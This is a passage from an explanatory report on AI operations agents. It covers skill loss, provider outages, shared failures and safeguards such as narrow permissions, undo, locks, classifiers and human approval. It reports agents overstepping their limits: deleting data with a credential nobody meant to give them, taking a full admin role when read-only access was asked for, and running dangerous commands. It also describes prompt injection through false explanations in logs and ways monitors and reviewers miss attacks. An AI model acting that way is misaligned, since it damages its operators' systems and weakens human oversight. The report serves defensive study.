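A manager may not be able to tell the difference from ordinary records. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted solution but gain different amounts of skill, depending on whether the AI replaced their practice or added to it. Tests that prohibit AI can help tell them apart. Similarly, two of the shop's engineers could approve the same rollback, one after following the reasoning and the other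 after glancing at it, and the incident report would look the same.

Outside such tests, much of the evidence is people's own impressions. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), professionals described becoming worse at planning and checking by hand. They may be right, but people are not reliable judges of skills they have stopped using. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that better evidence is scarce because large records of AI use rarely include any test of learning, and the experiments that test it have at most about a thousand participants.

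None of these studies tested engineers on live incidents, and operations work differs from the other fields in ways that could make losing an agent either harder or easier to handle. An engineer who returns to the shop's systems after a year may find that half of the programs have changed, whereas a doctor who returns to unassisted colonoscopy finds the same anatomy. Even an engineer who had lost no skill would then have to learn the systems again. However, an agent that records its evidence and actions leaves a much better account of the system than many human colleagues do.

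### A company that switched its automation off

The closest case to a withdrawn agent involves ordinary accounting software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, a specialised program had done nearly all the company's accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment. In 2015 the company decided to replace the program with a general accounting system, which left accountants to calculate depreciation by hand, typically in a spreadsheet.

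The accountants had lost some of their expertise during the years of automation. They had to relearn complicated procedures and thought they were likely to make mistakes. A later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), adds that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss while the automation is running.

This evidence comes from 18 interviews. The accountants disliked the change, which may have affected what they remembered, and nobody had measured their skills before the automation. But the software was actually withdrawn, and the case shows that software without a language model can create this kind of dependence.

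*AI Debris* (2026) uses this research to argue that removing an AI system does not restore the human abilities it displaced. That is true on the first day, but the accountants could relearn the work, so the practical question is how much time a company has for relearning. An accountant can spend a week on a difficult calculation, but the shop's customers will not wait a week for the checkout to work.

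### When the model provider is down

Many operations agents depend on a model that runs on another company's computers. Station70's incident agent, for example, is a "skill" (a package of instructions) that Anthropic's Claude can load, so the agent doesn't work when Claude is unavailable. Station70 does not allow its agent to apply fixes without a person, so its engineers at least keep practising repairs.

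Claude had outages on several days in August 2026, and Haranas counts them among the ten biggest cloud outages of the year. On 5 August, four Claude models had problems from about 3 a.m. until around noon Eastern Time, according to *Is Claude down for you?* (McNeal, 2026). *Claude Keeps Going Down, and Anthropic's Own Status Page Says So* (The AI Downside, 2026) counts around twenty incidents in the first 24 days of the month. The AI Downside is a critic's website, but its count comes from Anthropic's records, and it acknowledges that most incidents lasted well under three hours.

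Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records errors from 04:50 to 07:36 UTC on 24 August. Anthropic posted its first notice at 05:06, so for the first 16 minutes a customer whose agent had stopped working could not tell from the status page whether the fault was Anthropic's or the customer's.

"Elevated errors" means that some requests failed, but not necessarily all. Even a modest error rate can stop an agent, because an investigation takes many requests. In ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per investigation. If each step failed independently 5% of the time and the agent gave up at the first failure, it would finish only 20% of its investigations (0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20). If it could try each step three times, it would finish more than 99%. During an outage, however, failures tend to cluster, so retries help less, and thousands of agents retrying at once add to the provider's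 load, just as the shop's checkout program overloaded its payments.

A provider outage matters only if the shop has an incident at the same time. If the agent is unavailable 1% of the time and outages are unrelated to incidents, a shop with 50 incidents a year has about a 40% chance that at least one begins while the agent is down. For the two hard incidents, the chance is only about 2%. Short outages are therefore mostly a nuisance if a company's engineers can handle ordinary incidents, but much more serious if they can't.

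### A different model behind the same name

A provider can also change an agent's behaviour even if the organisation using it changes nothing. Some providers let a customer request either a model's general name or a fixed version of it. A customer who requests the general name gets whatever version the provider currently offers. A fixed version's behaviour is more stable, but only until the provider retires it.

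A new model is usually better on average, but it may be worse at something the organisation relies on. In Shah's test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ran dangerous commands on harmless records, which the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Switching to a newer model can also help. GPT-4.1 resisted false explanations better than the older GPT-4o.

A company would struggle to tell from its own incidents that a new version of its agent succeeds less often than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 incidents with each version. At 50 real incidents a year, collecting that many would take almost six years per version, so the company would have to test the agent on artificial faults instead.

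### Agents that need the systems they repair

An agent may also fail because of the incident that it is supposed to end. Engineers call this a circular dependence. The shop's agent needs a network to reach its model, a login service to obtain credentials, telemetry to see what is wrong and a control plane to make changes. Any of these can be the thing that broke:

| What fails | What the agent can no longer do | What an engineer might still use |
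|---|---|---|
| The link to the model provider | Choose its next step | Telemetry and the control plane, as usual |
| The login service | Obtain credentials | An emergency account that works without that service |
| The telemetry database | See the fault | Logs stored on individual machines |
| The cloud's control plane | Launch or reconfigure machines | Machines that are already running |
| The chat program used for approvals | Get permission for a change | A telephone |

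The measures in the right-hand column work only if somebody has prepared them. Engineers, like agents, need logins and telemetry and can get stuck without them. An agent also needs at least one more thing, its model, and it usually can't improvise as an engineer can, for instance by driving to the building where the machine is.

Whether an agent can still work during a network failure depends heavily on where it runs. When Takayama broke the route between a private network and the internet, AWS's agent could still propose the repair and carry it out because it did not need that route. An agent running inside the network and relying on an outside model would have lost its connection to the model just when the shop needed the agent.

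The AI companies also depend on other technology companies. According to Haranas, Microsoft's email outage in November affected both OpenAI and Anthropic. If their models had failed that day, the outage could have made it harder for employees to coordinate a repair. A company mapping what its agent depends on would ideally include the model provider's own suppliers, but most customers will not be able to get that information.

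### A hundred agents at once

The risk to the wider economy depends on what different companies' agents have in common. Agents that seem separate can fail at the same time if they share a component, which is called a common-mode failure. On 24 August, the errors affected several Claude models, Claude Code and the interface that other companies' programs use, so a customer could not rely on switching from one Claude model to another.

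Suppose 100 companies each have an operations agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The average number of failures is one a day, regardless of whether the agents share anything:

| | Nothing shared | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 fail on the same day | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

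If 100 agents each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, the probability that they all fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which in practice means never. If they all rely on a single component that fails on 1% of days, they will all fail together three or four times a year. The shared arrangement also looks safer on most days, because 99% of days pass without any failure.

Real agents are somewhere in between, but even a small shared risk changes the result greatly. If nine tenths of each agent's risk comes from its own company's mistakes and one tenth from a model provider that all 100 companies use, the provider fails on 0.1% of days, so all the agents fail together about once every 1,000 days.

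An agent failing at 100 companies at once is worse than 100 separate failures because the companies may all need the same consultant, who cannot help them all on the same morning. However, the agent's absence does no harm until a company's own systems have a problem. Each company would need a separate incident, unless a single event, such as a large cloud outage, broke both the customers' systems and the agents meant to repair them.

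When many companies use agents based on the same model, it may be more dangerous for the agents to make the same mistake than to go down at the same time. If a faulty update produced the same error message at 100 companies, their agents might all choose the same harmful remedy. Each company would notice an outage, but the harmful repair would look like a local decision. No one has reported this happening on such a scale, and differences in companies' tools and permissions would prevent some of it.

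### When a government forces a model out

An organisation can lose access to a model that still works. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the US government can use to exclude a supplier from its contracts. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

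*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ability also lets a provider change an agent's behaviour without the customer's involvement. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A contractor with a Claude-based agent therefore could not have predicted from the model's quality, or even from one court's ruling, whether it could keep using the agent.

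American officials have the opposite worry about Chinese models. Many of these models have weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that a company can download to run its own copy. The supplier cannot switch off or update that copy without the company's cooperation. Running its own copy removes much of the company's risk from provider outages and unannounced changes, but a government can still ban the model.

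The Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives raised this possibility in a report on 20 November (described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years. They named the maker of Cursor, the coding tool involved in the PocketOS deletion, as one American user of Chinese models.

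The prediction that replacing these models would take "years" comes from politicians who want companies to stop adopting them. Replacing the model in one well-documented agent might take days, but it would take much longer at a company that didn't know which of its products contained the model, or that had to repeat every security review. The prediction would be easier to judge if companies published how long it took them to replace a model, including the testing.

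### Can companies keep a way out?

One reply to these worries is that models are interchangeable, so the software around a model can send the same request to a second provider when the first one fails. If each provider is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be unavailable only 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year, compared with about 88 hours for a single provider.

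A second provider is a good defence against short outages, but its model may do the job much less well. In SREGym, STRATUS repaired only about half as many faults with Kimi K2.5 as with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Safety can change too, since warnings about untrusted text protect some models much better than others. A company that has never tested its spare model may find that it is unreliable only once it is in use. The company could reduce this risk by using the spare only for diagnosis until the main model returns.

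A backup model may also share the weaknesses of the model it replaces. All five models that Kim and colleagues tested misread data in most of their investigations. If thousands of companies choose the same backup, its provider will face a sudden surge of traffic when the first provider fails, much as Microsoft's remaining email servers did in November.

Engineers could also keep their skills through practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or providing a simulator where that was impractical. The shop could switch off its agent for one afternoon a quarter and plant a fault in a copy of its systems for the engineers to fix. The extra time they needed without the agent would be one measure of how much the shop depends on it.

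Drills can't prepare engineers for every failure because, as Bainbridge recognised, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. A drill that repeats last year's outage mainly teaches people to handle that outage. Engineers therefore have to practise general methods of investigation as well as particular repairs.

Whether practice is worth the money depends on the company. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of this choice, assumes that when a less skilled worker does a task instead of the AI, output falls today because the AI is faster or more accurate, but the worker builds skill that the company may need when the AI fails. In the model, progress in AI makes it cheaper to rely on the AI and harder to maintain the skill it displaces.

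Suppose a year of drills takes 32 hours of engineers' time at $100 an hour, or $3,200. Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. At that cost, the drills would pay for themselves if they had a 0.2% chance each year of shortening such an outage by an hour. A small business that loses $2,000 an hour would have to save more than an hour and a half of downtime every year, so it might reasonably accept some dependence instead.

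The strongest reply is that companies already depend on cloud services they could not run themselves. The shoe shop cannot build a data centre, and nobody thinks it should keep the skills to do so. It buys the service from specialists because they do it better. An agent may even reduce the shop's dependence on a single engineer who understands all its systems and could resign.

But AWS employs people who can repair AWS. Its engineers restored DynamoDB by hand when the automation could not, which helped even customers who knew nothing about the fault. The shop's payment program has no such outside team. If the shop's engineers leave that program to an agent, there may eventually be nobody who understands it. The comparison with the cloud is convincing for standard services that thousands of customers share, but much weaker for software that only one company runs.

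An organisation too small to have ever employed an on-call engineer has no incident-response skills to lose. Without an agent, its overnight outages would have lasted until morning. But the agent may let it build a more complicated system than it would otherwise have attempted, and losing the agent would then leave it worse off than if it had never had one.

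## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what do they cost?

A company can't prevent every bad decision by an operations agent, but it can limit the damage to its systems. Some safeguards block harmful changes, and others detect or reverse them afterwards. These safeguards cost money, slow down repairs or prevent the agent from fixing some faults.

### Separate permissions for reading and changing

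The simplest safeguard is to withhold write access from any agent that doesn't need it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reserves write access for a mitigation agent, which makes repairs, and an undo agent, which reverses failed repairs.

The detection and diagnosis agents read the most telemetry, but they can't change anything. A false explanation in a log could still reach the mitigation agent through their diagnosis.

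Write access can also be limited to specific actions. The shoe shop could allow its agent to roll back the payment program and nothing else. At PocketOS, a token that could only edit web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever commands the model issued.

Whoever sets narrow permissions has to predict which repairs the agent will need to make. One of Takayama's test repairs stopped because AWS's list of permitted operations did not include the one for restoring a firewall rule. A sandbox instead isolates an agent's tools from everything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. A team that gets tired of this work may grant the agent broad access instead.

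### Checking a change before it runs

A policy check compares a proposed change with written rules before the change reaches the system. The shop's rules might allow rollbacks to either of the last two releases and forbid deleting any database. An ordinary program can apply such rules the same way every time, however convincing the model's argument for an exception. Zhao and colleagues suggest placing a "broker" between the agent and its tools to check proposed changes against the rules, remove secrets, enforce budgets and record what happened.

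Fixed rules cover only the dangers somebody foresaw, so some companies add a classifier, a model that evaluates each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs). In another case, Claude chose a role with full administrative control after a user had asked for read-only access to billing data.

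A fixed limit on the number of pods would have prevented the first accident. The second is harder to prevent with a rule, because the error is the mismatch between the role and the request.

The classifier still misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then improved it, reducing its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. The classifier also needs some extra computing for each action, and it can block legitimate work. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, but Anthropic does not say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

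Another check is a dry run, which simulates a command and reports errors without changing anything. It takes little time and can catch a misspelt program name or an invalid setting. It can't show whether an older release will cope with today's traffic, and a correctly written command to delete the orders database would pass. Chen and colleagues instruct STRATUS to use dry runs where possible. The model could ignore this instruction, so a company would do better to have the surrounding software require a dry run.

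### Trying a change on one machine first

Engineers often apply a change to a small part of the system first, called a canary, and continue only if that part stays healthy. Suppose the shop's payment program runs on ten machines. If a bad repair breaks the first machine and the software stops making the change, about 10% of payments fail instead of all of them. This works even if nobody understands why the repair was wrong.

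The main cost is time. If the shop watches the first machine for five minutes, the other nine stay broken in the meantime.

A short trial also misses slow faults. The shop's faulty payment release took an hour to fill its memory, so it would have passed a ten-minute trial. The shop could use long trials for planned releases, when nothing is broken, and short ones for urgent repairs.

Some changes can't be tried on a small part of the system first. If the shop has a single orders database, a change to it affects every order at once. The agent can test the change on a copy, but the copy won't receive the same traffic.

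### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

A company can also let the agent try a repair and reverse it if it doesn't work. For STRATUS, Chen and colleagues formally promise that after each attempted repair, the system will be no worse than when the agent found the incident. They call this property Transactional No-Regression.

"Worse" needs a definition, so STRATUS gives each state $s$ of the system a severity:

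$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L.$$

$A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ is the number of broken service promises, and $L$ is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each problem counts. A complete outage has infinite severity.

STRATUS treats a repair as a transaction, a group of steps that it keeps or reverses as a whole. It records the current state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if the severity is the same or lower. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

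In one example from Chen and colleagues, moving programs off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, installing a bad version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS reverses the repair and the severity returns to 15.

Suppose the severity is $b$ when STRATUS detects the incident. Reading telemetry doesn't change it. A repair that STRATUS keeps leaves the severity no higher than before, and reversing a repair restores the earlier severity. By induction, the severity after any number of repairs is at most $b$.

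This reasoning depends on some strong assumptions.

Under the **single-writer** safeguard, nothing else may change the system during a repair. Suppose STRATUS records that the payment program has four copies and begins a repair. An autoscaler then adds two more copies to serve arriving customers. If the repair fails, restoring the recorded state removes the extra copies when the shop needs them. The severity measurement also becomes unreliable, because the extra copies may hide harm caused by the repair. STRATUS uses a lock so that only one of its own agents can make changes at a time, but the company has to keep its engineers and other automation from changing the same resources.

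**Faithful undo.** Reversing a repair has to restore the recorded state exactly. STRATUS keeps a stack of its changes and reverses the most recent one first. It rejects commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. If the undo agent restored only nine of ten settings, the problem could end up more severe than before the repair.

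The limit of 20 commands ensures that a repair reaches its final check and that the lock doesn't block other work for too long. But it limits only the number of commands, and a single command can take the whole shop offline.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the moments between repairs. In the example of the bad version, the severity doubled before STRATUS restored the system. Customers would have suffered from that, although the formal record shows a severity of 15 both before and after.

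The severity formula also leaves out security. If an attacker's false explanation led STRATUS to install an old release of the payment software with a known security flaw, the alerts might clear, and STRATUS would then keep the change.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the undo step helps on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
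|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |

GPT-4o is an old model, so the success rates are out of date, and 13 problems is a small test. The comparison is still informative because all three versions used the same model. Retrying hardly helped unless STRATUS first cleaned up after the failed attempt. But 13.5 minutes would already exceed the shop's downtime allowance for the quarter. A newer model might need fewer attempts.

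There is much less evidence from real companies. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability and scalability, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### What undo cannot restore

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside systems are hard to reverse, and that their rules may not recognise every destructive command. At the shoe shop, undo could fail in several ways:

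| Action | Why undo fails | What could still help |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only copy of the orders | There is nothing to restore | A backup that the agent has no permission to delete |
| Publishing a password | Somebody may already have copied it | Replacing the password everywhere |
| Publishing customers' addresses | Nobody can make strangers forget them | Blocking the agent's connections to outside sites |
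| Charging customers twice | The money has left their accounts | Refunds |
| Restoring an old copy of the database | Newer orders disappear | Saving the newer orders first and adding them back |

The last row shows that a rollback can itself cause damage. If the shop takes three orders a minute and the agent restores a copy from 20 minutes ago, 60 orders disappear. Returning to an earlier version of a program is much safer, as long as that version can still read the current data.

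Engineers can partly repair a password leak by replacing the password. This stops further misuse, but they have to update every program that uses it, and any program they forget will stop working.

A delay before permanent deletion, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows, makes some otherwise irreversible actions reversible. The company must pay for the extra storage. It also keeps data for longer than it intended, which may be a problem if a customer asked for the deletion.

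### When two agents change the same machine

STRATUS assumes a single writer, but a large company may have many agents and engineers working at once. When one agent is removing a virtual machine and another is replacing it, as in the example from Li and colleagues, the result depends on which of them deletes the machine first:

| First deletion | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By the replacing agent | It creates a new machine, and the removing agent, still retrying, deletes that one too | No machine |
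| By the removing agent | The replacing agent finds the old machine gone and creates a new one | A new machine |

Neither agent learns from the provider's error that the other has an incompatible plan. Retrying is a reasonable response to a temporary fault, but here it destroys the other agent's work.

Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a layer of software between the agents and the provider. It keeps a shared record of every resource, what depends on it, and who changed it and why. Each agent sees only the part relevant to its task, but CloudWeaver checks each request against the whole record before forwarding it.

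#### Locks at several levels

CloudWeaver locks resources while they change. An exclusive lock on a machine stops anyone else from changing it, and a weaker "intention" lock on the network that contains the machine shows that something inside the network is changing.

Suppose two agents are each creating a machine in the shop's network. Each needs an intention lock on the network, and two agents can hold intention locks at once, so they can work at the same time. A third agent trying to delete the network needs an exclusive lock on it, so it has to wait or give up. A single lock on the whole cloud account would also prevent this conflict, but it would make unrelated jobs wait for one another.

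#### Reserved capacity

Agents can also conflict without touching the same resource. Suppose the shop is allowed to use 20 processors and is already using 14. Two agents each check the limit, see six free processors and request four. Together, the requests would bring the total to 22, which exceeds the limit.

CloudWeaver reserves four processors for the first agent, which leaves two, so it delays or refuses the second request before it reaches the provider. If the first agent's machine fails to start, CloudWeaver releases the reservation. Two requests for three processors each could both go ahead.

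#### Does this settle the conflict?

In the conflict over the virtual machine, an exclusive lock prevents the two agents from changing it at the same time. CloudWeaver also shows the blocked agent which resource is in dispute and what the other agent is trying to do. The agent trying to remove the machine could then stop retrying and ask a person whether the shop still needs it.

But a lock controls only which task goes first. CloudWeaver creates a transaction for each request to the provider, and that transaction may not cover the whole plan to delete and recreate a machine. An agent that ignored the explanation might therefore still delete the replacement later. To rule this out, somebody has to decide which task takes priority. Li and colleagues suggest that future agents could submit multi-step plans for checking in advance, which would reveal the conflict earlier.

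Their preliminary test did not include this case. It consisted of six operations on Microsoft's Azure cloud, from three separate sessions. Two of the sessions each added a subnet (a section of a network) to the same network, and Azure does not allow two such additions at once.

| Method | Time | Successful operations |
|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| Every operation as soon as its own prerequisites are ready | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
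| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

CloudWeaver made the two subnet changes one after the other while unrelated work continued. This took 22.6% less time than doing everything in sequence, but about seven seconds longer than the method that failed once.

Six operations show that the idea works, but not how it would perform with hundreds of agents. Li and colleagues also used formal methods to prove that the locks cannot leave agents waiting for one another forever. A company would still need accurate rules for each cloud provider and have to send its changes through CloudWeaver. An engineer who used the provider's website during an emergency could bypass the locks.

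### Does human approval work?

Human approval can stop harm that no rule covers, but it slows down repairs. STRATUS retried at least five times on more than 30% of its test problems. If an engineer took five minutes to approve the first attempt and one minute to approve each of five retries, approvals alone would take ten minutes.

The delay would be worthwhile if reviewers reliably caught dangerous changes. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who used its coding tool in an artificial environment. Once per session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

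Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these results, and the testers' mistakes could not damage a real system. An on-call engineer who sees one proposal a night, for a system they know, would probably read it more carefully than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

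In another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed agents' requests as they came up approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task, a far smaller share than in Anthropic's test. Rules that participants wrote in advance worked less well, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than approval requests did in the first group of 94 people. To write a good rule, people have to imagine the harmful action before they see it.

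#### Careful reviewers also miss errors

Apart from fatigue, reviewers can miss defects because their checks don't expose them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence needed to expose a defect that caused no visible error. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A reviewer can therefore spend ten minutes checking and still approve the same defect as someone who spent three seconds.

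Giving more information to people overseeing an agent doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they checked a long list of an agent's steps.

Requests can also tell reviewers too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give them enough information to judge, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. (Some reports had both problems.)

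None of these studies followed engineers through live incidents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of AI oversight use artificial tasks. The results are good evidence that approval can fail, but poor evidence of how often it would fail in a particular operations team.

#### Fewer and better requests

One remedy is to have agents ask people for approval less often. Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), asking reviewers about every action let more danger through than asking less often, but this result follows from Turan's assumption that reviewers get tired.

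It is hard to decide which actions are important enough to require approval. If the agent decides, a dangerous action that it mistakes for a safe one will run without approval. The shop could instead require approval for fixed categories of action, such as every change to the orders database.

It may also help if the agent asks a person to approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users of its coding tool reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a single command. This suggests that people read plans more closely, although they may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger. A good request to approve the shop's rollback would show which machines will change, the evidence for the diagnosis, and how to reverse the change.

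A company can also test its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. It also recommends that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work. The shop could plant one bad proposal a week and use software to prevent it from running. That would give it about 50 measurements a year, but it would take some engineering time and probably cause some annoyance.

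### Which safeguards depend on the model's judgement?

A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes, but a safeguard that depends on the model's judgement can fail at the same time as the model. The table separates the rule itself from whatever enforces it:

| Safeguard | What enforces it | Does it depend on a model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only or narrow permissions | The cloud provider's access controls | No |
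| Fixed policy rules | An ordinary program | No |
| A trial on one machine | Deployment software with fixed health tests | No |
| Backups that the agent can't delete | Separate permissions | No |
| Automatic undo | Recorded states and ordinary software | No, if the software decides when to undo |
| A classifier | A second model | Yes |
| Human approval | A person | Partly, because the person often relies on the agent's explanation |
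| "Never delete a database" in the instructions | The agent's own model | Yes, entirely |

The safeguards marked "no" can still fail. Access controls may contain a software flaw, and an agent may find a credential that nobody meant to give it, as happened at PocketOS. A more capable agent may be better at finding such flaws and credentials. A company therefore has to keep the rules, the backups and the credentials that control the rules and backups out of the agent's reach.

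Approval may become harder as models improve, because a better model can write a more convincing explanation for the errors that remain.

Safeguards that depend on a model are still useful. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked many commands that narrow rules might have missed. The shop could use a classifier for coding work on test machines and fixed limits for its orders database, where even one error in a hundred would be too many.

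### Giving an agent more authority in stages

Zhao and colleagues propose that companies start with the agent's least dangerous work and expand its authority as evidence accumulates. The first action to automate should be frequent, reversible and easy to test. For the shop, rolling back the payment program is a good candidate.

| Stage | What the agent does at the shop | What the shop needs before moving on |
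|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Nothing yet | Accurate records of what each program depends on, and telemetry with clear sources |
| Replay | Diagnoses last year's incidents | A comparison with fixed rules and with what the engineers did |
| Shadow mode | Investigates live alerts without changing anything | Repeated good diagnoses, including correct decisions to ask for help |
| Supervised changes | Rolls back the program after approval | Successful trials on a small part of the system, with working checks and undo |
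| Acting alone within limits | Performs approved kinds of rollback without asking | Continued monitoring, a kill switch and a person for unfamiliar cases |

Before each increase in an agent's authority, the organization should be able to say which tools the agent can use, which of them can change the system, what triggers a rollback, and what kind of test supports the increase. Good answers on a benchmark would not justify letting the agent act alone in production.

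Zhao and colleagues also want companies to withdraw an agent's authority when conditions change. The agent should go back to shadow mode if the company changes its telemetry or tools, or if the agent begins to attempt actions outside its limits. The same reasoning applies to a new version of the model. This is stricter than granting permanent permission after a trial of a few weeks.

The main drawback is the time this takes, especially for small companies. To be 95% confident that an agent's rollbacks succeed at least 95% of the time, the shop would need 59 successes in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). With ten suitable incidents a year, that would take almost six years. A large cloud provider might have that many incidents in a week. The shop could plant faults in a copy of its system, but that would give it only E1 evidence.

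The stages are sensible and draw on practices at several companies, including the narrow list of actions that made Narya testable. But Zhao and colleagues do not compare companies that followed the whole sequence with those that did not, so nobody yet knows how many accidents it would prevent.

### What governments recommend

Official advice is more cautious than the products on sale. The joint guidance that CISA and its partners released in May 2026, published by the Australian Signals Directorate as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

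The agencies' more detailed recommendations cover most of the safeguards above. They want people to approve high-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent should stop and ask for help when it is uncertain, and it should not be able to change its own permissions or edit the logs of its actions.

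The agencies also warn that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. STRATUS's severity formula has a similar gap, because it counts alerts and unhealthy machines but not missing updates.

The limit to low-risk tasks makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent rule. A permanent rule would exclude the shop's payment rollback, and probably most of the work for which companies buy operations agents. The agencies also explain how to approve high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never meant to handle them. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

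This guidance is advisory, so a private company can ignore it. Australia also has a standard for its own government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for kill switches and rollback, so that staff can halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state.

If an engineer stopped a shop's AI agent halfway through a repair, five payment machines might be running the old release and five the new one. The engineer would then need a record of what the agent had changed, and enough knowledge of the system to finish the job or reverse it.
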